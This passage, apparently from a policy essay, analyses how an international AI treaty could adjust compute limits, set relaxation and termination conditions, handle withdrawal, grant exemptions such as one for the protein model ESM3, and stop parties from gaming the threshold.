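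The earlier text on the *If Anyone Builds It* website uses majority voting. Its fifteen-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they can't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting can approve it. Since the quorum is ten, six governments could change the limit over American and Chinese objections. This would be fast, but it is hard to imagine either country accepting it, and both would have the means to ignore the result.

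Giving the power to a single body doesn't guarantee speed either. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of treaty proposals, lists three precedents for letting one body revise a compute threshold: the EU AI Office, the US Secretary of Commerce and, under a vetoed Californian bill, a state agency. In the EU, the Commission must update the 10²⁵ figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 it was planning to brief member states on an update (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). That October its research arm published six studies on regulating general-purpose models, which covered compute thresholds among other subjects (MLex, 2025, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*). By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026,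 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The figure was still 10²⁵ in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. So even a number that looks technical involves a political choice about who bears the burden, which is a fair objection to leaving it to experts. Finke expects the same difficulty with an expert council on AI risk. Governments might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and they would see its decisions as a limit on their sovereignty. There would be less trouble if experts only measured how much compute a given capability now requires and governments decided how much capability to allow.

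The third option is to let the figures change automatically. Ansari points out that the AI Act has no formula for this. A simple one would be

F = F₀ / gᵗ

where F₀ is the figure at signing, t is the number of years since then, and g is how many times less compute a given capability needs each year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold rate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, half of the 2025 estimate. The table applies both to the skeleton's figures.

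| Years after signing | Training limit if g = 3 | Training limit if g = 6 | Cluster limit if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 167 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 28 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 5 |

With a formula, the annex updates unless governments agree to stop it, so a veto no longer weakens the treaty by blocking updates. But the parties have to agree on g, and after three years the two rates give training limits that differ by a factor of eight. No formula would predict a sudden jump like the transformer. At the sixfold rate, the cluster limit also falls to five H100s within three years, and inspectors can't reliably find clusters that small.

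A combination looks more workable than any of these rules alone. The treaty could include a schedule of falling limits that governments accept when they sign. The technical body could tighten the limits further in an emergency, and a tightened limit would stay until the council agreed to lift it. Loosening any limit would need consensus. A country with few large clusters could abuse this by refusing to lift a limit that mainly hurt its rival. The treaty could therefore cap each emergency cut at a factor of ten and make it expire after a year unless new tests supported it.

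### Loosening the limits and leaving the treaty

If the danger passes, the parties will want to train larger models again. Finke calls a condition for raising the compute limit a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement a termination condition. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly covered what happens when a state wants to leave early.

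Finke grades possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have a precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the most accurate condition but is harder to verify. A period without AI incidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could deliberately cause one. Such a period would also be weak evidence about larger models that nobody had yet been allowed to train.

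Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This avoids having to define safety before anyone knows how. However, a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Developers who expected that would spend the last year or two preparing for the agreement to end. Finke acknowledges that fixed time limits in general have this problem. The MIRI draft has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years.

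A two-level treaty makes the choice less stark, because the parties could raise the annex figures while keeping the prohibition. A system that people can't reliably stop would stay illegal however much compute was allowed. Finke makes the related point that a restriction might not need relaxation conditions if it captured the danger accurately, without using compute as a proxy.

The two proposals differ even more on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, other parties could still respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

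What happens to a departing state's chips matters more than how much notice it gives. A state that left with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours at full speed, so other governments would get almost all their warning before it left. This is why MIRI regards departing states as an outsized risk, as its coalition would hold most of the world's AI hardware. But the United States or China seems unlikely to hand over its data centres when leaving. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003. Many governments don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has nuclear weapons regardless. A more modest rule would keep inspectors in the departing country's data centres until the notice period ended, so that rivals at least knew what they were facing.

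### Burden, certainty and consent

A presumption covers harmless users as well as dangerous ones, and it will cover more of them every year if the threshold doesn't change. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold, as the schedule above does, would cover many more. The technical body could reduce the work by approving whole categories in advance, as the MIRI draft allows for self-driving vehicles and medicine.

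But such exemptions can be too generous. ESM3 is a model trained on proteins, which a medical exemption might cover. It took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk under the Act's catch-all, because of its other properties. A category should therefore lose its exemption if a model's abilities give inspectors reason to look more closely.

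ESM3 also shows why critics say catch-alls weaken legal certainty. A developer can calculate the number of training operations in advance, but it can't easily predict whether a regulator will consider its model dangerous at a tenth of the published threshold. The AI Act's wording adds to the uncertainty. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the law as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a "systemic risk", and criticizes the definition of the second term, which is in a separate article, as confusing.

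A rule that covers things the drafters didn't foresee will leave some uncertainty, but a treaty can limit it. The technical body could publish its criteria and give reasons for each designation. The AI Act is a partial precedent, since the Commission must publish a list of designated models, and a provider with new reasons can ask for reassessment after six months. That wait is tolerable when designation brings extra safety duties, but a company whose harmless product is banned might not survive that long, so the treaty should allow an earlier appeal.

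Governments may also refuse to be bound by limits they never ratified. A parliament that approved a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might object to being bound by one of 10²³. The parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted binding adjustments by majority vote, but they were giving up much less. Aarne and Petrie note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that their scheme could not stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips that broke a new threshold. A published schedule helps because parliaments can see several years of limits before they ratify. The treaty could also require fresh consent for any lasting change that departed from the schedule by more than, say, a factor of ten.

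The hardest problem may be that parties can use one level of the treaty to undermine the other. A developer could stay below the annex figures and cite that as proof of compliance. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model runs. It finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares places any duty on compute used to run a model. A government could also misuse the general prohibition by accusing a rival whose work was far below the figures, in order to get inspectors into the rival's laboratories.

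It would help if the main text stated that staying below the figures does not prove compliance with the prohibition, and required anyone alleging a breach below the figures to give evidence to the technical body before inspectors visit. Companies would still want protection for relying on a published number. The treaty could spare them penalties for work done below the figures before a designation, as long as they stopped when told to. Governments would get no such protection, so a government that deliberately designed a secret project to stay below the figures would still be in breach.
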